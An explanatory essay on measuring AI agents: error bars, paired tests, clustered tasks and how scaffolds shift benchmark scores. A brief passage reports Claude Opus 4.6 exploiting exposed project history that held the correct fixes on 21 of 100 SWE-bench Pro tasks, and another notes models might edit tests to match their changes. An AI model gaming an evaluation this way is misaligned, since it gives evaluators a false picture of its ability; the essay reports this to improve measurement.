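A reader can ignore the task term when the claim concerns only the tasks tested. This is the case for a company that wants an agent to produce the same 100 monthly reports and tests it on all 100. With the variances used above, the standard error is then √(0.10/100), or 3.2 points, after one run and 1.4 points after five. "Our agent solves more of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks than any other" also concerns only the tasks tested. The task term is needed for broader claims, such as "Our agent is the best at working on a command line" or Meta's phrase about "personal and professional agentic tasks".

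Published intervals follow both conventions, so two intervals of the same width can mean different things. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, keeps its set of tasks fixed and resamples only the repeated runs. It uses the bootstrap, which draws a new set of results at random from the observed ones, recomputes the average, repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages. The resulting interval covers only luck on those tasks.

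*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of learning programs, resamples the tasks instead. It ran each hosted agent once and warns that its intervals reflect only the choice of tasks. But they also reflect the agent's luck on each task, because that luck affects the results being resampled. Resampling can't separate these two kinds of error. It would miss only luck that affects a whole run at once, such as a slow server.

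### Comparing two systems task by task

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 89 tasks once. A solves 79 and B solves 75, so A leads by 4.5 percentage points. They both solve 71 tasks and both fail 6. A alone solves 8, and B alone solves 4.

The 77 tasks with the same outcome for both agents don't help to show which is better. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results of this kind, and it uses only the 12 disagreements. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4, in either direction, is

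p = 2 × [C(12,8) + C(12,9) + C(12,10) + C(12,11) + C(12,12)]/2¹² = 2 × 794/4,096 ≈ 0.39

Two equally good agents that disagreed on 12 tasks would produce a lead at least this large 39% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that A is the better agent. To reach significance at the 0.05 level, A would have needed to win 10 of the 12 tasks (p = 0.04), which is a lead of nine points.

Developers rarely publish results for each task, but the two totals allow a rough check. The best case for A is that it solved every task B solved and four more. Even then, the 4-to-0 split gives a p of 2/2⁴, or 0.125. A 5-to-0 split gives 0.06 and 6 to 0 gives 0.03. When each system has done one run, a lead of fewer than six tasks can never be significant at the 5% level by this test. That means a lead below 6.7 points can't be significant on 89 tasks, nor can a lead below 6 points on ZeroBench. On larger benchmarks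 the two systems usually disagree on more tasks, so the lead normally has to be well above six tasks.

Pairing works because it removes the difficulty that both systems face. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when both systems tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. In the constructed example, adding the two variances as if the agents had faced separate tasks gives A's lead a margin of error of 10.0 points. Pairing the results, by taking the difference between the agents on each task, reduces it to 7.6. Turkel and colleagues found a larger reduction. They calculated that the smallest lead they could detect 80% of the time with their 84 tasks was 18.3 points without pairing and, for a typical pair of models, 9.2 points with it.

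Two systems can differ even when their margins overlap. The margins of all 13 models in *OpenGameEval* overlapped, yet paired comparisons separated 34 of the 78 pairs. Testing 78 pairs at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms even if all the models were equally good. 15 of the 34 differences remained after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when more pairs are tested.

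The five best models scored within 1.1 points of one another but did well on different tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by only 0.1 points on average, but they differed by a clear margin on 17 tasks, and one did better on 8 of these and the other on 9. All five models solved the same 27 of the 84 tasks more than half the time, and at least one model did so on 58. A buyer with a particular kind of work could have good reason to prefer one of these models, but the average score wouldn't show which.

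Scores on individual tasks can also show where a lead comes from. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and found a lead of 0.054. One task, with a difference of 0.300, accounted for all of it. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

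Both systems must attempt the same tasks in the same state. In another of Jarmak's experiments, one arm altered the software project before passing it to the agent and the other did not, so she treated the planned pairing as invalid even though the task names matched. Missing results can also distort a comparison. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 21.4% for Gemini and 9.5% each for Claude and o3. But on the 70 prompts where all three agents had grades, no pair differed significantly, and the disagreements were evenly split, which means the acceptance rates were equal. Gemini's lead must therefore have come mainly from prompts outside the shared set.

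Dong, Zhan and Hu applied paired tests to three public leaderboards. Among the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. On OSWorld-Verified, where they had task-level results for seven of the top ten, two leaders differed significantly from lower-ranked systems, but no two adjacent systems did. On SWE-bench Verified, the method detects a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between adjacent systems was 1.4 points.

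The same 500 tasks were more useful two years earlier. In September 2024 the top ten spanned 19.2 points and fell into three distinguishable groups. The benchmark has not run out of difficult tasks for individual agents, since each of the current top ten still fails at least a fifth of them. The agents have simply drawn too close together for 500 verdicts to rank. (The agent at the top of a long list also tends to have been lucky, which biases its score upwards.)

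### Several tasks from one source

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. If a benchmark has five questions about each of 20 images, a system that misreads one image will probably miss several of the questions about it. Those 100 questions therefore provide less information than 100 questions about separate images would. The same problem occurs when many tasks use the same website or software project.

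Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per source, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. With five questions per image and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 100 questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and at a score of 50% the margin of error grows from 9.8 points to 17.

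When the results for each task are available, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which needs no separate estimate of ρ:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks i and j from the same source, sᵢ is the score on task i, and s̄ is the overall score. A pair adds to the standard error when both results are above average or both are below it. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, Miller found that the clustered standard error for Anthropic models was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where each mathematics problem appears in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

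Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of problem sources affects the variability of benchmark scores. Qiu drew many small benchmarks from GSM-Symbolic, a large set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals did not account for this change and contained the right value only 51% of the time.

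Tasks from one software project are much less alike. Qiu put ρ at about 0.034 for a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, but even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from 12 projects, an average of about 42 each. If the projects were equal in size, the design effect would be 1 + 41 × 0.034, or 2.4, and the margin at a score of 80% would grow from 3.5 points to 5.4. The wider margin applies to claims about programming in general, not to claims about these 12 projects alone.

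Tasks with a common source are not always correlated. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* use only 11 game worlds, but when Turkel and colleagues repeated their calculations using worlds instead of tasks as the unit, the average ρ was zero and the standard errors grew by 6%. A developer who has results by task can check for this correlation in minutes.

The check becomes unreliable when there are very few sources. Qiu resampled whole projects from sets of 40 tasks, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the right value 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. A single project can't show how much projects differ. Widening the ordinary interval with a ρ from other agents' published results on the same benchmark raised the figure to about 94%. Clustering also affects paired tests. If A reads one image better than B, it may win four questions about that image, and McNemar's test will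 treat them as four independent results.

### Miller's advice and the small-sample objection

Miller wants developers to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and the number of clusters when questions share a source. For comparisons between two models, he asks for the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. In an invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats a rival called Galleon by 3.1 points on 164 programming questions and by 2.7 points on the 2,500 clustered questions of MGSM. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions, and only this difference is statistically significant.

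He also advises developers to work out beforehand what lead a benchmark could detect. The formula resembles the one for the number of runs, with the variance between tasks added:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n)

Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two systems' chances of success. σ²_A and σ²_B are their average variances within a task, K is the number of runs, and n is the number of tasks. With plausible values and no variation between runs, detecting a 3-point lead takes about 970 independent questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. For a benchmark of 198 questions, he calculates that running each model ten times instead of once would lower the smallest detectable lead from about 13 points to about 7.5. With the same values, additional runs could not lower it below 6.6 points.

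GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, illustrates the problem. Popular testing programs use different prompt wording and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and repeating the test with one unchanged setup produced about as much variation.

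A 6-point gap between two developers' GPQA scores could therefore be due to chance alone. The test could still easily have missed a real prompt effect of 3 or 4 points, because at scores near 77%, an unpaired comparison of two single runs on 198 questions reliably detects only differences of about 12 points or more. Since every setup used the same questions, a paired comparison over many runs would be far more sensitive.

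Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this way of calculating such margins is unreliable for small benchmarks. The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, but the approximation is poor when there are few results. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates and found that nominal 95% intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

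The failure is plainest near 0% and 100%. A system that solves all 20 tasks of a small benchmark has an estimated standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if another 20 tasks were certain to go equally well. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With ŝ for the measured score and z = 1.96, it is

[ŝ + z²/(2n) ± z√(ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

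The Wilson interval is centred roughly on the score the system would have had with two more successes and two more failures. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%. For an agent that solves 85 of 89 tasks, the ordinary interval is 91.2% to 99.8%, and the Wilson interval is 89.0% to 98.2%.

They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, that is 83.9% to 99.9%. To compare systems A and B, a program draws a success rate for each from its distribution, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often A's rate is higher. If A solved 79 of 89 tasks and B solved 75, A comes out ahead in about 80% of draws. That is reason enough to choose A if someone has to pick one today,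 but a developer who calls A the state of the art on that basis would be wrong about one time in five. This simple version ignores the pairing, but Bowyer and colleagues also supply a paired version and one for clustered tasks. In their simulations with few clustered questions, even Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow.

The two papers disagree less than it seems. Both recommend error bars and paired comparisons, and Miller's formulas are meant for large numbers of questions. On a benchmark of 100 tasks or more, changing how the interval is calculated moves its ends by about a point for scores in the middle of the scale, far less than clustering can. The choice matters more at the extremes, where many leading systems now score, and the better interval takes one line of code.

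### Why benchmarks stay small

Good benchmark tasks take a lot of money and labour to make. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract. FrontierMath needed more than 60 expert mathematicians for about 300 problems. Agent tasks also need scoring software, and Dong, Zhan and Hu report that each OSWorld scoring script took twice as much effort as the task itself. Tasks also need maintenance, since some turn out to be faulty and others break when outside software changes.

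Dong, Zhan and Hu found median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 per attempt at a task for four of the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. At those prices, 15 runs of all 89 tasks would cost roughly $600 to $3,300. Developers can therefore afford to shrink the run term by adding runs, but shrinking the task term would require someone to write and check hundreds of new tasks.

A small benchmark is enough when the gap between models is large. In *OpenGameEval*, the best model led the weakest by 15 points. The smallest gap its 84 tasks can reliably detect is 6 to 12 points, depending on the pair of models. A small benchmark can also support a claim that a system almost never does something. A system that succeeds 3% of the time has a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 independent tasks in a row, so a system that fails all 100 probably has a true success rate below 3%.

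Tasks can also yield more than a pass or a fail. ALE-Bench has just 40 programming contests, but it records how well each program does. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that its contest scores separated the top ten models into three groups. When they reduced the same results to whether a model had matched the median human contestant, all ten tied. They also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, but report only a pass or a fail. On one task, where the goal is a faster program, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two.

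Finer scoring doesn't always help. MLE-bench is a set of data-science competitions where few attempts beat the gold-medal standard. Pass-or-fail scoring separated its top ten models into four groups, while finer scoring separated them into three. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, only 18 of the 89 tasks measure a quantity, so separating close rivals on the rest would still require more tasks.

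## How the software around the model changes the score

A lead on a benchmark can come from the scaffold, the software around the model, rather than from the model itself. Among the 60,000 attempts described earlier, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a more elaborate one, a gap far too large to be chance.

### How each part can turn a failure into a success

Zhang and colleagues built three scaffolds and compared the logs of tasks that one scaffold failed and another solved. The minimal scaffold does little more than pass messages between the model and the computer. The improved one also manages the model's memory and handles errors, and the full one adds checks on the work.

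The prompt can keep a model from failing a task despite finding a sound fix. SWE-bench Verified scores a fix by running the project's original tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group's prompt therefore tells the model not to modify those tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a method, change the tests to match, and then fail the original tests even though its fix was sound.

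A scaffold's prompt can also contradict the benchmark's instructions. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that a scaffold instead told agents to return an answer and mark it as false. Some agents then explained why they had no answer, and the explanation was scored as a wrong answer.

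The tool list determines what information the model can find. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) describes a task in Ansible, a program for managing servers, where the fix belonged in a low-level function. Most agents searched for matching words, found the high-level code and stopped. Auggie, a coding agent from Joobandi's employer Augment Code, can search by meaning, and it found the function. But more tools don't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite an example in which the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and success rose from 80% to 100%.

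Some tools give the model access to the correct answer. The test machines for SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, contained each project's full history, including the correct fix. The scaffold SWE-Agent hides that history when it lists files, but the simpler mini-SWE-agent did not. Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents, describes a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this access on 21 of 100 tasks.

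How a scaffold handles the model's earlier steps matters more as a task gets longer. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold adds every step to the model's input, up to about 200,000 tokens. The improved scaffold limits the input to 32,000 tokens, summarizes older steps and retrieves the five that best match the current one. With the minimal scaffold, the model often found a plausible fix but then lost track of relevant information, ran out of steps or broke something else. With the shorter input, its work was more focused and its fixes were smaller.

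Retries protect the model from faults unrelated to its ability. If a command times out, the minimal scaffold passes on the raw error and the model has to work out what happened. The improved scaffold tries the command up to three times, waiting longer each time, and reports any remaining error in a standard form.

Self-checking catches false progress. The improved scaffold sometimes accepted a fix that passed the target test but broke others, or treated a test command that ran no tests as evidence of success. The full scaffold flagged these cases before the agent submitted and could return the agent to an earlier state. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, which could arise because an agent already close to a solution has more to check.

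The stopping rule sets when an attempt ends, so an agent that needs 60 turns fails if the limit is 50. According to Morph, some models on Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro leaderboard had 50 turns and a cost limit, while others had 250 turns and no cost limit. Scaffolds can also differ in which submissions they accept as the end of an attempt. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold accepts an empty submission, while their improved and full scaffolds reject it.

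### When the scaffold does the model's work

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In this benchmark, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. It has to fetch every page, repeat failed requests, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the result. The published scaffold did all of this, leaving the model almost nothing to do. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

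The scoring also checked only the form of a submission, not its contents, so invented records received 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones. The researchers reran seven models five times each on one task, both in the published scaffold and in a bare one that left every decision to the model. In the published scaffold, all seven submitted identical files, so even correct scoring produced a seven-way tie. In the bare scaffold, under correct scoring, four models scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.

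GPT-4o failed because it tended to ask for a page number that was off by one. In 30 further attempts, it succeeded in all 14 where it eventually tried another number and failed in the other 16. If the scaffold fetches the pages itself, the score doesn't reflect this weakness.

The bare scaffold is biased too, because the model must also write out the whole set of records. Llama gathered about 83% of the records when a scaffold handled the paging and the final file, but submitted an empty set when it had to do everything. Its score of zero on the bare scaffold is therefore weak evidence of how well it deals with a faulty service.

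### The same model in different scaffolds

The largest public comparison is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For the paper that introduced it, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 tasks, they compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for repairing software, with a generalist scaffold that has the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark. SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, that benchmark's specialized scaffold did better than the generalist one in 9 of 12.

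Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified Mini in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper for those scores, but the paper didn't test that model. The scores come from a later results page on the leaderboard's website, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*. The gap is 17 of 50 tasks, or about 3.6 standard errors even if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The SWE-Agent run cost $506 and the generalist run $128, which suggests that the model did considerably more work in SWE-Agent.

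The generalist scaffold sometimes scores higher than a specialized one. On the same page, it scored 74.5% on GAIA, while a scaffold made for web research scored 30.9%. A reader could not have predicted from the scaffolds' descriptions which would do better.

The leaderboard also includes a multimodal benchmark, Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on website tasks such as setting the filters in a shop. The scaffold SeeAct has the model analyse screenshots, while Browser-Use uses browser automation software. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company. GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored within two points of each other, but the first cost $171 to run and the second cost $1,577.

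Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking. These are the largest differences it found, and a typical switch would matter less. In Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.8% on the same benchmark with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 83.4% with the open-source OpenCode.

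Some apparent scaffold effects are too small to distinguish from luck. Morph describes a September 2026 test in which a team at the research institute imec ran two open models in three scaffolds on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32. The largest gap, five tasks out of 64, could easily be chance. The difference in cost was clearer, as GLM-5.3-Flash cost half as much to run in OpenAI's Codex as in the other two scaffolds.

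τ-bench, which simulates customer service, comes with four scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of the three models they tested. But they ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, on 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. They report that the differences weren't significant.

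### Where 45.9% and 55.4% come from

Zhang and colleagues, citing Morph's page on SWE-bench Pro, write that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the benchmark's 731 public tasks in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

The lower score is easy to confirm. It comes from Scale AI, which made the benchmark and ran the models in SWE-Agent, and it has a margin of 3.6 points. The higher score is doubtful. A chart by the software company Quesma (2026) listed it as self-reported in April 2026, and a June 2026 copy of Morph's page, hosted by Wombatech, no longer contains it. Morph's *Augment Code vs Claude Code in 2026* gives a score of about 34.8% for the same model in the same scaffold.

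Two other groups published tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Joobandi ran three commercial agents on all 731 tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used Terminus-2, which gives the model little more than a command line.

| Scaffold | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 45.9% | Scale AI |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
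| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | Center for AI Safety |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |

Anthropic itself reported 51.6%. The other scaffolds therefore beat SWE-Agent by 4 to 6 points, about half the 9.5 points that Zhang and colleagues use. Some of that lead may come from differences between the testers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mattered about twice as much as the model, because six leading models spanned only 4.9 points in the standardized scaffold. With the better-documented scores, the difference between scaffolds is about as large as the difference between models.

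Two systems described as running the same model may not both run only that model. The SWE-rebench benchmark team suspects that Claude Code's results depend partly on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Claude Code uses for some actions.

Joobandi's test is weak evidence for the claim in its title. Auggie leads Claude Code by about 15 of the 731 tasks. By McNemar's test, that lead is significant only if the two agents had different outcomes on no more than about 50 tasks. Two runs of one unchanged system on *WatchPoint* had different outcomes on 11.5% of tasks, which would be 84 tasks here. Augment Code also sells Auggie, the winning agent.

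### Three models in three scaffolds

Public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show what caused a difference in score. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in the minimal, improved and full scaffolds described above. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, keeping the benchmark's mix of difficulty, and ran each of the nine combinations of model and scaffold twice. Every agent was limited to 50 steps and 120 seconds per step. The table gives the average of the two runs.

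| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The variances are in squared percentage points. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 59.0% across the three scaffolds, and its scores were 4.0 below, 0.5 below and 4.5 above that average. Its variance across scaffolds is therefore (16 + 0.25 + 20.25)/3, or 12.17. The scaffold variance is 18.48 when averaged over the models, and the model variance is 2.37 when averaged over the scaffolds, a ratio of 7.8 to 1.

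The ranking of the models also changed with the scaffold. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds make nine comparisons, and in six of them the model that scored higher in one scaffold scored lower in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

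More computing doesn't seem to explain the full scaffold's gains. Across the three models, it used about 82 million tokens, fewer than the roughly 109 million the minimal scaffold used.

### Testing the result against chance

The median standard deviation between runs in the 60,000-attempt study was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, a variance of 2.25. With 100 tasks, the variance is five times as large, or 11.25 for one run and 5.6 for an average of two. If all three models were equally good, chance alone would produce an average model variance of about 3.8, which is two-thirds of 5.6 because the formula measures each score's distance from the average of the same three scores. The measured 2.37 is smaller, so by this estimate the experiment found no difference between the models.

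The evidence for a scaffold effect is much stronger. Its variance of 18.48 is almost five times what chance would produce. The average score over all three models rose from 53.2% with the minimal scaffold to 63.2% with the full scaffold. With six runs per scaffold, that 10-point gain has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

The six reversals are much weaker evidence than they seem. Across three scaffolds, each pair of models can produce either no reversals or two, so six is the maximum for three pairs. If the models were equally good and luck alone set their order in each scaffold, all six reversals would occur 47% of the time. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

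The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point, but a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by almost 5 points. Nine pairs that close would be extremely unlikely by chance. These models may be far steadier than the ones in the earlier study, or something may have kept the runs from being independent. If the steadiness is real, the model variance is more than noise, though the half-point gaps are still too small to trust. The scaffold effect holds in either case.

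The ratio of 7.8 doesn't carry over to other comparisons, because it depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. They picked three models with similar coding scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on the leaderboard they used) and designed the scaffolds to differ. The minimal scaffold lacks features that most working agents have. The same calculation on the 60,000-attempt study, at the suggested temperatures, gives a model variance of about 206 and a scaffold variance of about 74. That study falls outside the thesis because its models differed widely in ability, but it shows how much the choice of models affects the ratio.

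Zhang and colleagues say that a grid of comparable models with more model variance than scaffold variance would be evidence against their claim. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists scores from February 2026 for five models in three established scaffolds. The model variance is 8.9 and the scaffold variance is 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5 led in all three scaffolds, by 2 to 7 points. Wizwand only collects scores, so these results suggest the claim may be wrong but do not refute it.

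Results on CORE-Bench Hard fall in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 33.3% and 62.2% across three scaffolds. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Claude Code*, four Claude models scored between 42.2% and 77.8% using the Claude Code scaffold. All these results fit a weaker form of the thesis, that the choice of scaffold can easily change a score by more than the few points separating close rivals but doesn't usually outweigh a large difference between models.

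### Instructions, time and self-checking

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that has to find a specialist scientific model published by other researchers, work out how to operate it, and use it to solve a task. They varied five parts of the agent's configuration at once: how much they told the agent, whether it reasoned in writing and kept that reasoning, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, how long it could run, and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it used. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each task.

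The table covers the three tasks where the specialist model beats the language model on its own. Each effect is the difference between a part's best and worst settings, divided by the standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Part of the configuration | DNA regions | Galaxy images | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the task | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Size of the model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
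| Written reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to check the answer | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on every task. It also reduced cost and made the agents' predictions of their own scores more accurate. But the settings ranged very widely, from no information to a complete recipe for the task, and this kind of ranking again depends on the settings the researchers chose. The result matters for benchmark claims because a developer can write such a recipe into a scaffold's prompt, so two agents could face the same tasks with very different amounts of help.

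The galaxy task is a multimodal one. From 20 sets of images, the agent estimates redshift, a measure of how far a galaxy's light has stretched on its way to Earth. The score, R², is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for giving the average every time. The specialist model reached 0.753 and the language model alone −2.701. Wiedmann and colleagues report the share of this gap that the agent closed:

share closed = (agent's score − language model's score)/(specialist's score − language model's score)

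The agents closed 75% of the gap on average, but always predicting the mean would have closed 78%, and the agents' average R² was −0.109. The language model alone does so badly on this task that almost anything looks like progress. The researchers therefore also count how many runs clearly beat the trivial answer, and on this task more than half of the completed runs did not.

A time limit that suits one model can put another at a disadvantage. More time raised the largest model's score but lowered the scores of the two smaller models, even though more of their runs finished. The researchers suggest that a weaker model uses the extra time to continue with an approach that isn't working. For Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested separately, time mattered more than information.

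Asking an agent to check its work had very little effect. The share of runs that checked an answer against reference data rose from 19% with no request to 22% with the firmest one. A tool that scored the current answer roughly tripled that share and raised the scores on every task. The tool used the correct solutions, so no fair benchmark could include it, and Wiedmann and colleagues treat it as the upper limit of what a checking tool could do. A weaker tool, such as one that uses separate practice data, might still help more than a prompt.

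### One scaffold for all, or a grid

To credit a lead to the model, a developer has to run every model in one shared scaffold or in each of several scaffolds. The second option makes a grid of results. The smallest grid has two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, scoring and stopping rules in every run.

A grid shows whether a lead depends on the scaffold. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points in one scaffold and by 2 in the other. The 3-point difference between those leads is the interaction, the part of the result that belongs to neither the model nor the scaffold alone. It comes from four scores where a lead comes from two, so its variance is twice as large:

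Var(interaction) = 4σ²/n

If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point lead over another model in one scaffold 80% of the time takes 4 runs of each model, or 8 in total. Detecting a 3-point change in that lead between two scaffolds takes 8 runs of each of the four combinations of model and scaffold, or 32 in total. This is probably one reason why few evaluations test every model in every scaffold.

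Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring how much AI can do. The programmer Simon Willison says that a leaderboard that gives every model the same system prompt compares them fairly but doesn't measure the quality of the scaffolds.

The main objection to a shared scaffold is that it may suit one model better than another, as SeeAct and Browser-Use did. The Center for AI Safety found that OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, by 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same in Terminus-2 as in Anthropic's own test, so comparing it with GPT-5 in Terminus-2 would have put GPT-5 at a large disadvantage.

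Giving every scaffold the same token budget can still put some at a disadvantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two products with METR's own scaffolds. Each model originally had the same budget in every scaffold, 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR warns that this may have been too little for Claude Code and Codex, which may need more tokens for the same work.

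The handicap may be shrinking. GPT-5.4 gained much less from Codex than GPT-5 did, and Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, the top three models in September 2026 all ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 97.0%, so a plain scaffold clearly didn't hold it back much. Zhang and colleagues disagree that better models will make the problem disappear. They point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved but hasn't removed them. Both can be true, since a benchmark near its ceiling leaves little room for any scaffold to help, while longer and harder tasks may still need one.

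Developers can fit a tailored scaffold to the test. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated search that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by repeatedly rewriting the scaffold. If a developer ran such a search on the benchmark's own tasks, some of the gain would probably disappear on new ones. In a more direct case, Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of an expensive evaluation after discovering that a scaffold in τ-bench's official software included actual benchmark tasks among its worked examples.

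Defenders of tailored scaffolds reply that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial because people use whole agents. Zhang and colleagues agree when a company is choosing a product, but the claim then has to name the product. "Auggie scores higher than Claude Code" compares two agents that used the same model, so it can't show that one model is better than another.

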